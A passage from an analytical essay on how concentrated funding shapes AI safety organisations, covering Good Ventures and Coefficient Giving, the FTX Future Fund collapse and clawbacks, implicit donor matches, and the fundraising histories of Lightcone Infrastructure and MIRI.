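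Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged his work on two rival sources of funding, SFF and Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed was meant to let new donors give to this kind of work, and he had asked Open Philanthropy to cover its development and running costs. After about six months of delays, by his account, staff told him they would pay only for his work on LessWrong.

Another commenter thought the refusal was reasonable because Tallinn was the obvious person to pay for a system that distributed his own money. The commenter's other reason was that a grant from Open Philanthropy would have amounted to regranting, in which a funder gives money to someone else to choose the projects, adding a decision-maker but no new donor. Habryka conceded that the refusal was "not a crazy decision", but said the purpose had been to attract donors beyond Tallinn. Moskovitz said he was sorry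 to hear that staff might have dissuaded him, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

Both men said they wanted more funders, and their later actions support this to some extent. Habryka later planned a better version of SFF's grant platform, which he discussed with Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Moskovitz now gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons, and in 2026 he gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another group on Todd's list.

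Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed about whether a new donor should also use Open Philanthropy as an adviser. Moskovitz said that his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors, and offered to leave its board. Habryka doubted that this would be enough, because staff who relied on Good Ventures to fund most of their grants would still consider its preferences when advising others. He guessed that a donor with more than about $200 million should hire staff away and set up separately. Someone else replied that many think tanks had started with one funder and gradually built their own reputations.

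The answer depends partly on how much other donors give. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024, after discounting grants that other donors would have made anyway. Muehlhauser rejected the figure, particularly for his own team. By Coefficient's figures, which apply no such discount, other donors supplied about a fifth of the money it directed in 2025, so it has at least become less dependent on Good Ventures.

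Some commenters suggested that Moskovitz could give a large sum, with no conditions, to an independent body that would make its own grants. He had once proposed this himself, but colleagues had told him it was naive to expect critics to respect the separation. As an example, he said people in San Francisco resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. Habryka agreed that an independent body would not protect Moskovitz from blame, but thought it would still have diversified the field's funding.

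### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to be getting a second donor on the scale of Good Ventures. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, and his Future Fund opened in February with a first-year target of between $100 million and $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported. When FTX failed, the fund had not yet paid many of its awards in full.

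By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI. In an unusually large experiment in regranting, the fund gave more than a hundred people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. It checked their proposals mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. These regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI grants, at an average of roughly $180,000. The fund also ran an open call that drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and funded 69 of them.

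A grantee funded by three regrantors had only one donor in the previous section's formula, because all three were spending Bankman-Fried's money. The funding still looked diverse to the grantee, who had persuaded three people with different tastes. If one of them lost interest, the other two might continue.

*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that the fund's whole team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022. The team wrote that there were "many committed grants" that the fund would probably be unable to honour. Other organisations that Bankman-Fried had financed also stopped paying. The investigative newsroom ProPublica learned that the instalments it expected in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Its leaders told staff that other resources would keep the work going, which an organisation with a single donor could not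 have promised.

Grantees who had already received their money then found that they might have to give it back. In the United States, the people managing a bankrupt company's assets can demand the return of some payments made before the collapse in order to repay creditors. These demands, called clawbacks, can apply even to gifts that the recipient accepted in good faith and has already spent.

FTX's lawyers worked down a list of over 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest. A court-appointed examiner found in 2024 that they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, as Molly explained in *FTX Examiner Report*. She worked with Open Philanthropy's legal team, which put together resources for charities caught up in the case. FTX's lawyers had decided that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth, but Molly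 knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters anyway. She also advised readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see whatever they wrote in reply to her, which probably made it harder for grantees to share information.

Organisations that returned money often returned all they had received. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers working on risks to humanity's survival, gave back all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many effective altruism projects, paid $26.8 million. This was 100% of what the two received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to ChainCatcher's *A charity has agreed to repay approximately $26.8 million in donations*. Organisations that had not settled or heard from a court faced uncertainty until November 2024,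 when the two-year limit on new claims ran out, according to Molly's *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*.

The risk of clawbacks shortens the runway an organisation can count on. Suppose an organisation spends $1 million a year and has no other income, so its $1 million reserve would last twelve months. If it spent a $500,000 FTX grant last year and may have to repay it, it can count on only six months, and it must decide whether to lay people off before it knows whether anyone will demand the money back. Good Ventures' grantees lost future income but could rely on what they had already received.

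The collapse also damaged Moskovitz, the surviving large donor. He wrote that having a second foundation had not shielded him, since outsiders now saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's ideas. While FTX was growing, he had felt that the field was on its way to having many funders, and after the collapse he became fixated again on how few it had. Another participant in the thread thought people had been wrong to treat two large donors as enough variety. Before 2022 this participant had encouraged people not to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, and he said he largely regretted that advice. Years of modest gifts from people in ordinary jobs would not have replaced FTX's money, but they would have kept some small organisations open while those organisations looked for more.

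### What a large expert funder can do

Organisations accept these risks because a large funder with expert staff can act fast and promise money for two or three years, which a crowd of small donors can't easily do. A public appeal could hardly match the speed of the Future Fund's 72-hour reviews or Coefficient's twelve-day approval. Multi-year funding also lets an organisation hire people who would not leave a secure job for a six-month contract.

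Above all, a large funder such as Open Philanthropy can investigate before it gives. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) describes one process for selecting all its causes, in which staff look for, among other things, problems that affect large numbers of people. The same approach let it fund AI safety work nearly a decade ago, when few people had heard of the subject and an appeal for small donations would probably have failed.

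Coefficient Giving lists several results of its grants. It paid Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of tests that developers and government institutes use to find out how dangerous a new model could be in a hacker's hands. It supported BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people. It also backed work at two American think tanks on how to secure AI hardware and the files that contain a trained model. Coefficient Giving chose these examples of success itself, and nobody knows which of them would have happened without its support. Cybench is the most persuasive, because funding it required foreseeing that governments would want such a test and judging which researcher could build it.

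The events of 2024 exposed a weakness in this argument, which is that a grantee that has convinced an expert adviser is safe only as long as the donor follows the advice. Moskovitz wrote that he had long deferred to Open Philanthropy but no longer trusted its judgement enough to do so by default. Habryka predicted that its staff, if asked, would say they could no longer make a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and objected only to Habryka's calling the change "huge".

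### Coefficient's case for more funders

In October 2025, a day after Berger's update, Coefficient Giving published its appeal to other donors. Besides the blind spots and the shortage of money described earlier, it gave two reasons why other donors are needed. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good projects, such as some conservative AI policy groups, and its money is a handicap for others. The source of a donation matters more to a policy group, whose opponents will ask who pays for it, than to most charities, such as those that buy malaria nets. A right-of-centre group is more persuasive if it has right-of-centre donors, and a group that works on European law is more persuasive if it has European ones. Todd had made a similar point about think tanks outside the United States, many of which did not want to appear to be under American influence.

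When outside donors ask Coefficient for advice, it can typically recommend grants that it believes are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the last grants Good Ventures would make before stopping. Those are the grants Good Ventures finds least attractive, so the estimate doesn't imply that outside donors do 2 to 5 times as much good as Good Ventures does on average.

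The appeal does not explain how Coefficient arrived at the range. Coefficient also has an interest in recruiting donors, and its partnerships team was already advising more than twenty of them on AI safety. Todd's estimate that the bar was 1.5 to 3 times higher gives the range some independent support, because if excluded projects have to look that much better to get funded, the next one in line for funding should also be worth that much more. His estimate came from a different grant round, but he knew the same people and shared many of their assumptions.

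I expect the multiple has fallen since. It exists because Good Ventures leaves good projects unfunded, and it shrinks when someone else funds the best of them or Good Ventures changes its mind, both of which have happened. The estimate also assumes that donors get Coefficient's advice, which small donors do not. A small donor who picks a well-known organisation may be paying for work that Good Ventures would have funded anyway.

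Organisations that want more donors have to find them, but grants in this field often cover little more than the cost of the work. One commenter on the 2024 cuts compared this with a growing business, which might put 20% to 60% of its costs into sales and marketing. A non-profit that receives $200,000 for a project costing $200,000 has nothing left to pay for a fundraiser. He suggested that 20% to 40% of Open Philanthropy's money might go towards finding new donors, either directly or through larger grants that let organisations do it themselves. His percentages were guesses, but a large funder that wants its grantees to depend on it less may first have to give them extra money for fundraising.

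### The implicit match

Many of the best organisations that Coefficient Giving funds want less than half of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Coefficient points out that this creates an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor leads to about a dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal matches.

The size of the match follows from the limit. Suppose that an organisation will accept at most a share s of its income from its main funder, and that everyone else gives X dollars. If the main funder gives G, its share is G / (G + X), which must not exceed s. Rearranging gives the most it can contribute:

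G = X × s / (1 − s)

Each outside dollar therefore lets the main funder give s / (1 − s) dollars. That is $1 (0.5 / 0.5) with a limit of 50% and $4 (0.8 / 0.2) with a limit of 80%. The next table assumes the main funder is willing to give at most $800,000.

| Limit on the main funder | Unlocked by each outside dollar | Outside money needed to unlock the full $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 | $2,400,000 |
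| 50% | $1 | $800,000 |
| 80% | $4 | $200,000 |

A generous match runs out quickly. With the limit at 80%, the first $200,000 from other donors brings in all the money that the main funder was prepared to give, and further outside donations bring in nothing more. There is also no match if the main funder did not want to give more, because then the limit isn't restricting its giving. To find out if a match is available, a small donor has to ask the organisation whether it is turning money away, and how much.

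The value of a match also depends on where the unlocked dollar would otherwise have gone. If Good Ventures has a fixed budget for AI safety, the match only moves its money from one organisation to another. The gain from the match is then the difference in value between the two organisations, which could be small. The match is worth its full amount only if Good Ventures would have kept the money or spent it on something much less useful.

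An organisation that is at its limit of 50% of income from its main funder loses $2 for every outside dollar that disappears, because it must also turn away a dollar from that funder. With an 80% limit, it loses $5. If an organisation with that limit receives $200,000 from small donors and $800,000 from Good Ventures, and the small donors give a quarter less, it loses $50,000 from them and must either turn down $200,000 from Good Ventures or break its own rule.

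## How Lightcone Infrastructure moved from foundation grants to individual donors

Lightcone Infrastructure lost the support of FTX and Good Ventures, and it now raises much of its money from individuals. It runs LessWrong, an online forum that has published many influential essays on AI risk, and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. It also owns Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, which it rents out for conferences and training programmes. A core team of about seven people does most of the work, including design jobs for other groups. In 2025 they built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI that drew more than 9 million views.

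The websites and the campus both cost more than they earn. Habryka estimated that advertising would earn LessWrong about $40,000 a year, while the site costs more than $1 million. Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest.

### From one foundation to 600 donors

Open Philanthropy supported Lightcone in September 2022, and in 2023 it recommended two more grants worth $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was for the rest of Lightcone's work and was an "exit grant", the last payment a funder makes before it leaves. Open Philanthropy was therefore already ending its support for part of Lightcone's work before Good Ventures announced its cuts in June 2024.

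Those cuts ended the rest of the funding before Open Philanthropy's staff had decided whether to renew it. Eli Rose, the grantmaker who evaluated Lightcone, later wrote that he didn't know what they would have decided. He thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but suspected that the value of extra money fell faster there than at many other grantees. So Lightcone might have lost some of the money even if Good Ventures had not withdrawn.

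Lightcone reported costs of about $10.5 million in a year when it was renovating Lighthaven with heavy support from FTX. It made deep cuts afterwards and also had to settle with the FTX estate.

In 2024 Habryka moved Lightcone out of the charity that had legally housed it and started asking the public for money. A page on Manifund raised $82,005 towards a goal of $1 million, and the donors who commented there gave between $10 and $5,000. A larger fundraiser at the end of the year raised just over $2 million from about 600 donors, but Lightcone needed $3 million because it owed two years of mortgage interest. SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, made up the difference in mid-2025. Without them, Lightcone would have borrowed against a property next to Lighthaven, at rates Habryka called "pretty bad".

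The average gift in that fundraiser was more than $3,000, and Habryka acknowledged that Lightcone relies more on substantial private donations than on many tiny ones. One reader complained that the title of the next appeal, which mentioned bitcoin, seemed aimed at the rich rather than at people who might give $20. Still, $3,000 is only about 0.1% of the $3.1 million Lightcone received in donations in 2025, so most of the fundraiser's donors were small in the sense used here. The largest individual gifts made public were between $100,000 and $150,000, or 3% to 5% of that year's donations.

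Lightcone's totals also put a rough limit on its largest donor's share. About $2 million of the $3.1 million came through the fundraiser. If SFF gave all of the remaining $1.1 million and nothing through the fundraiser, its share was about 35%, and the effective number of donors was at most 8. That is far less concentrated than the typical Good Ventures grantee Todd described, which had an effective number of about 1.6.

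Lightcone's largest single source of income in 2025 may have been a customer of its Lighthaven campus rather than a donor. MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, paid about $1.2 million to use the campus that year, which was 19% of Lightcone's total income of roughly $6.3 million. On the same assumption, SFF supplied about 17%. MATS has since decided to move its summer programme to its own premises. Habryka expected the loss to disrupt 2026 but to raise income eventually, because MATS paid less per day than almost anyone else. Lightcone can look for other tenants, but few donors were looking for a grantee like it.

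### The December 2025 appeal

By December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month of runway. In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) asked readers for about $2 million to get Lightcone through the next year, though he hoped to raise $3 million.

SFF had promised to match 12.5% of donations up to $2.6 million, adding at most $325,000. The second column below shows how much other donors had to give to reach each total if the match counted towards it, as it did on the appeal's progress bar.

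| Total raised | Needed from other donors | What Habryka expected |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1.4M | Below $1.24M | Close, sell Lighthaven and find a home for LessWrong's archive |
| $1.4M | $1.24M | Survive by mortgaging the neighbouring property |
| $2M | $1.78M | Continue as before, with at least one new major project |
| $3M | $2.68M | Expand and build up a reserve |

The match was only 12.5% because Lightcone was still repaying an advance for its settlement over FTX, a donor that had collapsed in 2022. Tallinn and an affiliate of SFF had provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on future grants. Until Lightcone has forgone $1.29 million, it receives only half of what SFF recommends for it. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, so each $100 donated in 2025 brought in $12.50 in matching funds and reduced the advance by another $12.50.

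The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had recorded $1,457,155 by June 2026. This is a minimum for the whole appeal, because the page would miss gifts made by other routes. Habryka had invited people with large amounts of cryptocurrency to contact him directly, and some foreign donors gave through intermediaries or swapped donations with Americans. Even the recorded sum was enough to avoid closure. If it excludes the matching funds, the total would be about $1.64 million, still short of the $2 million needed to continue as before.

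Telling donors how much Lightcone needed to avoid closing made the stakes clear, but it also made the appeal harder to understand. The progress bar's first goal was $1 million, and two readers thought this was the amount Lightcone needed to survive. Habryka replied that $1.4 million wasn't a natural milestone either, since reaching it would still mean major cuts, and he didn't want donors to focus on it too much.

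### What Lightcone could say and build

The best evidence of Lightcone's independence is Habryka's criticism of its former funder. He publicly attacked the cuts in 2024, and in the new appeal he wrote that Coefficient seemed to keep "some kind of blacklist" that excluded Lightcone. An organisation a month from running out of money would normally have good reason to be polite to the richest grantmaker in its field. Small donors may deserve only part of the credit for this independence, because Good Ventures had already withdrawn its funding and Habryka had little more to lose by offending it.

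It is harder to name projects that Good Ventures would have refused to support. Lightcone built a website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book from MIRI, but Moskovitz donated to MIRI the following year. Lightcone also built one for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the US Democratic Party to moderate its positions. Some readers of the appeal disliked Lightcone's involvement, and the report's team asked for a disclaimer that hiring Lightcone did not imply support for Lightcone's views.

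Lighthaven's policy on guests is a better example. Habryka refuses to stop event organisers from inviting speakers he disagrees with, including controversial ones such as the political writer Richard Hanania. Moskovitz seems unlikely to pay for a venue with that policy, since he does not want to answer for the community's choices.

Individual donors did not cover everything the foundation might have funded. Habryka wanted to keep building systems that help several funders choose grants together, but Lightcone did less of this in 2025, largely because it lacked money. He had also been reluctant to apply to Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran, because of the conflict of interest.

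One individual donor who had given Lightcone $100,000 the year before decided to give nothing in 2025. The donor still valued LessWrong, but was unenthusiastic about "influence campaigns", the Democratic Party and most conferences, and wanted the team to spend more time on research and inventing new things. A Lightcone employee discussed these objections at length and mostly defended the existing plans. The gift was equivalent to about 3% of Lightcone's 2025 donations, so losing it did not force the team to agree.

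Habryka now wants to avoid depending on another group, and would prefer that no more than about 40% of Lightcone's money come from leading AI companies or their employees. This limit would create an implicit match, with each dollar from other people allowing 67 cents from this group, or $800,000 in a $2 million budget. One commenter argued that twenty independent-minded employees with different opinions would be much safer than a single foundation. Habryka agreed, and said he regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy. But he thought that people in the same social circle tend to share beliefs and could all stop giving at once if Lightcone disagreed with them. He made an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considered less exposed to those pressures.

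### What fundraising did to its priorities

With $2 million, Habryka expected to keep developing LessWrong and Lighthaven, continue working with MIRI and the team behind *AI 2027*, and hire one or two people. With more, he hoped to build AI tools for LessWrong, make more material about AI risk for the public, and help distribute the money expected from AI company employees. Donations did not bind him to these plans, and he told one donor that he certainly didn't want to promise not to invest in new projects.

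Parts of the appeal fit the worry that public fundraising favours work that makes good publicity. The first project it described was *AI 2027*, which almost every potential donor would have heard of. Habryka claimed that Lightcone deserved about 30% of the credit for the scenario, while the *AI 2027* team separately estimated closer to 15%. He admitted that it was not obvious whether the attention had been good for the world.

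But Lightcone spent about eight months of staff time in 2025 rewriting the code behind LessWrong, a project with little appeal to anyone outside the site. The publicity work may also have another explanation. One employee, speaking only about personal priorities, thought such work could have much influence for only about two years, and expected to return to less visible work afterwards. If colleagues agreed, the team might have chosen the same projects even if a single patron had funded it.

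The fundraising took time, though the total is hard to estimate. The appeal was almost 15,000 words long, and Habryka answered questions in the comments. Lightcone offered a T-shirt to people who gave more than $1,000, a plaque to those who gave more than $2,000, and the chance to have a room or another structure on campus named after them to those who gave more than $20,000. Each reward takes a little work to provide, which a foundation grant would not require.

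Small gifts from abroad are especially inconvenient. Habryka thought it would take him more than 40 hours to set up an easier way for British donors to claim tax relief, so he had not done it. One existing service charged at least $250, a quarter of the smallest gift it accepted. As he remembered it, a German intermediary had stopped working with Lightcone because it handled too little money to justify the effort.

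### Donors' questions and Lightcone's answers

During the previous fundraiser, a pseudonymous commenter calculated that Lightcone was paying six people $1.4 million, or about $230,000 each, and asked why an organisation in danger of closing did not halve their salaries. The commenter also suggested charging Lighthaven's regular customers closer to the most they would pay. Habryka's policy is to pay roughly 70% of what he is confident his staff could earn in industry, although salaries had not risen for some time and had drifted below that level. He included the criticism in the 2025 appeal's collection of outside opinions about Lightcone.

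Other donors complained that they couldn't choose which project to support. One argued that a website like LessWrong could run on a tenth or a hundredth of the money, and that donors who valued only the site had to pay for everything else too. Another wanted to fund Lighthaven and suspected that LessWrong did more harm than good. Manifund's Austin Chen, who gave $5,000 in 2024, suggested making Lighthaven a separate organisation because running a good website and running a venue take different skills.

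Habryka compared the problem to wanting to invest in DeepMind when only Google's shares are for sale. He also pointed out that reserving gifts for LessWrong would not change Lightcone's spending unless those gifts exceeded what it already planned to spend on the site. If Lightcone plans to spend $1 million on LessWrong and receives $300,000 marked for it, it can move $300,000 of its other money elsewhere. He said he cared what donors thought and encouraged them to say so when giving, but he could hardly have satisfied both critics, because one wanted to save the part that the other wanted to drop.

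Mikhail Samin, who had once given $50 through Manifund, made the most hostile case. In November 2025 he advised people not to donate, partly because Lighthaven had hosted an event where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. According to Samin, Habryka had also said he would let AI companies use the campus for recruitment, perhaps at a higher price, and some donors who had expected the venue to reduce the danger from AI now regretted their gifts. Samin also had a personal complaint about how Habryka responded after Samin told him about another group's plans. Samin then asked him to use the information only to cooperate with that group, and Habryka refused to be bound by a request made afterwards. Samin also thought LessWrong could be run for much less.

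Several readers said they could not judge the second complaint because Samin kept the details confidential. One of them would not recommend donating to Lightcone either, but found the case unpersuasive.

On the first complaint, Habryka replied that Lighthaven was not a neutral business. He said he would probably give DeepMind's alignment team a discount, charge Anthropic's somewhat more, and charge a group working to make OpenAI's models more capable far more. Samin quoted a 2024 comment in which Habryka had said he would rent to such companies for a fair price and "maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka insisted that his policy had not changed and that Samin kept misrepresenting it. The two statements are compatible, but a donor who had read only the 2024 comment would not have guessed how high the extra charge could be. Samin's wish for a clear public policy was reasonable, even if the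 rest of his case was weak.

Small donors could hold Lightcone to account only to a limited extent. They got detailed answers in public, and the appeal listed Samin's recommendation against giving. But the critics could not make Lightcone cut a salary or separate its projects, and could only withhold their own donations.

Small donors also relied on research that none of them would have paid for alone. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, asking what had helped them, and in 2023 it surveyed about 350. From the first survey, it estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Rose warned that such surveys mostly miss the harm a project does, partly because they reach people it helped. Even so, Lightcone was still using the results to persuade individuals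 more than a year after the cuts. If no large funder repeats the survey, future donors will have less evidence for deciding where to give.

Many people gave mainly out of gratitude. One donor gave $3,000, reasoning that LessWrong would be reasonably well funded if all its users followed a similar policy, but thought that money beyond what Lightcone needed to avoid severe cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Others may have followed a few prominent writers. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, promoted the appeal in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*. Zvi Mowshowitz, another popular blogger, called Lightcone his top choice and disclosed his ties to it. If a scandal turned both writers against Lightcone, many donors could stop giving at once.

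### The mortgage and the remaining large funder

Lightcone's funding is less concentrated than it was, but it still owes about $1 million in interest on Lighthaven each year, however much donors give. Without that payment, the campus would have made a surplus of about $600,000 in 2025 instead of a loss of $400,000. Lightcone also had to pay interest deferred from 2024, which took about a third of the year's donations. If a pending application for a property tax exemption is approved, it would save about $300,000 a year, which is most of the campus's usual loss.

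The EA Infrastructure Fund is unlikely to give to Lightcone again, because Habryka expects its new leaders to worry more about reputation. SFF is the only large foundation that still funds Lightcone, but about half of its evaluators typically cannot recommend money for Lightcone because of conflicts of interest, many of them friendships with its staff. Lightcone would work off the $1.29 million it must forgo only after SFF had recommended about $2.58 million and paid out half. Moskovitz, who had stopped funding Lightcone, also helped to finance SFF's main round in 2026, so SFF's money is no longer wholly separate from his.

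A mortgage lender who will not accept another late payment could force Lightcone to sell the campus, whereas a donor who loses patience stops giving. If the lender is also a donor, the largest-donor share understates how much Lightcone depends on that person.

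## How small and large gifts have shaped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has depended at different times on a few early patrons, public appeals, grants from Open Philanthropy and donors who grew rich from cryptocurrency. It has also changed strategy several times, most recently from technical research to warning the public about AI. Its history therefore offers some evidence on whether donors decide what an organisation works on.

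### Early backers and a public critic

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was completely wrong, as MIRI (2024) recounts, and around 2003 the institute began working on making such systems safe.

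Few rich people cared about AI safety in MIRI's first decade, and small donors paid for a substantial part of its budget. The larger backers included Jaan Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation. Each has given about $1.6 million in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

Tallinn defended the institute in a 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. In the transcript (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn hoped for practical tools such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AI system if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky was not persuaded, and a year later he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

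He put the chance of disaster above 90% even for an AI system whose designers believed they had proved its goals safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He expected software that only gives advice, as a route planner does, to be safer than software that acts by itself, and complained that the institute had ignored this option. He also saw signs that the organisation was ineffective. He concluded that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money than by giving it, though he did not say it should have no funding.

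Karnofsky had no grant to cancel, so he could only try to persuade the institute's staff and supporters. Many of them read his post, which became the most-upvoted article LessWrong had ever had, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director and later a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the others were mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described comprehensive changes already under way, so Karnofsky can take only part of the credit for them. In 2013 the institute took its present name and began to concentrate on mathematical research.

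### The 2015 summer fundraiser

In the summer of 2015 MIRI let donations determine how fast it would grow. Nate Soares, by then its director, published five fundraising targets between $250,000 and $6 million. The lowest would let MIRI add one to three researchers, $500,000 would allow a team of ten within a year, and $6 million would pay for a second team with a different approach. The fundraiser had no matching gift because the large donors who would normally have funded one gave directly.

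Soares (2015) told readers that they would "collectively decide how quickly we develop as an organization". His fundraising appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser and equal to about 40% of the institute's income that year. It passed the second target but fell well short of the third, which was $1.5 million. Donors had some control over how fast MIRI grew, but Soares had already decided how the institute would spend each amount.

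### Open Philanthropy's grants

Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy. The transcript in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) shows him questioning MIRI's leaders about what individual researchers were doing, an example of the unusual access a possible large donor gets. By 2016 he was one of three people responsible for deciding on a first grant to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review some of MIRI's best recent work, and one of its programme officers spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. They concluded that the work was roughly what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that other lines of research looked more likely to reduce the danger from AI.

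Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap. It doubted its own assessment, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on explaining the problem and compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time the review had taken. It admitted that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and said it chose the one that would most accurately signal its attitude. The size of the grant therefore mattered to MIRI beyond the money, because other donors could read it as a verdict on its work.

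MIRI (2016) called Open Philanthropy's grant the largest it had received so far and said its growth plans still relied on other donors. It expected $1.6 million to $2 million from them that year, so Open Philanthropy would supply between a fifth and a quarter of its income.

A year later, sooner than planned, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. The main reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), was one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of most of the advisers' arguments, but it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Matching Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year would have taken about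 520 donors giving the average amount from the 2015 appeal, twice as many as that appeal attracted.

A committee set the size of later grants by combining its members' judgements. It chose $2.65 million over two years in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019) and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. When one donor gives 60% of the money, the effective number of donors cannot exceed 2.8, however many others give.

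Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had agreed to give $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later abandoned the partnership, but other funders covered his share and MIRI lost nothing. MIRI had no such protection when BERI gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected. A large intermediary can therefore protect a grantee from the loss of a donor, although the grantee then depends more on the intermediary.

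### Cryptocurrency gifts and six years without a fundraiser

People who made money from cryptocurrency were supporting MIRI by 2017, when one anonymous investor gave $1.01 million. That December, MIRI (2017) passed its final fundraising target and used up a $300,000 match. In May 2021, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two gifts worth almost $20 million together. The same anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, unexpectedly gave ether worth $4,378,159.

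The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so $2.5 million could cover roughly a third to just under half of a year's costs without the donor renewing the gift.

MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. It had planned one for 2024, but found that it still had $16 million, enough for just over two years, because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well.

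### The 2025 fundraiser and the gifts that followed

A year later MIRI expected its reserves to fall to $10 million. It had spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted to hold two years' expenses, or $16 million, so it set a fundraising goal of $6 million, with a stretch goal of $10 million (MIRI, 2025). SFF promised to match the first $1.6 million, which left $4.4 million for other donors.

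*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3,402,437, which was 57% of its goal but more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. Donors gave $1,802,437 of this, or 41% of the roughly $4.4 million sought before matching, and the match added $1.6 million. MIRI thought that weak cryptocurrency prices might have reduced giving.

Donors also gave most of the money in the final week. They had given $514,853 before 25 December, less than a tenth of the goal, and gave another $1,287,584 from that date on, including $582,427 on the last day. The match deadline coincided with the end of the American tax year, so people had two reasons to give by 31 December. As a result, MIRI could not tell until the last week how many people it could afford to hire.

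MIRI estimates that about 350 people gave, counting all anonymous donors as one. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money, averaging about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. The overall average was $5,150 per donor, but only about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, so a minority must have given much of the total.

Small donors have become less important to MIRI's budget since 2015. The summer appeal in 2015 raised enough to run the institute for four to five months at that year's rate of spending. The 2025 donors gave almost three times as much, but that would pay for less than three months of the 2026 budget.

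MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete its fundraising goal. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

| Source | Amount | Share of the fundraiser | Share including the 2026 gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors | $1,802,437 | 53.0% | 11.1% |
| SFF | $1,600,000 | 47.0% | 9.8% |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | – | 17.8% |
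| Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | – | 61.3% |
| Effective number of donors | | 4.5 | 2.4 |

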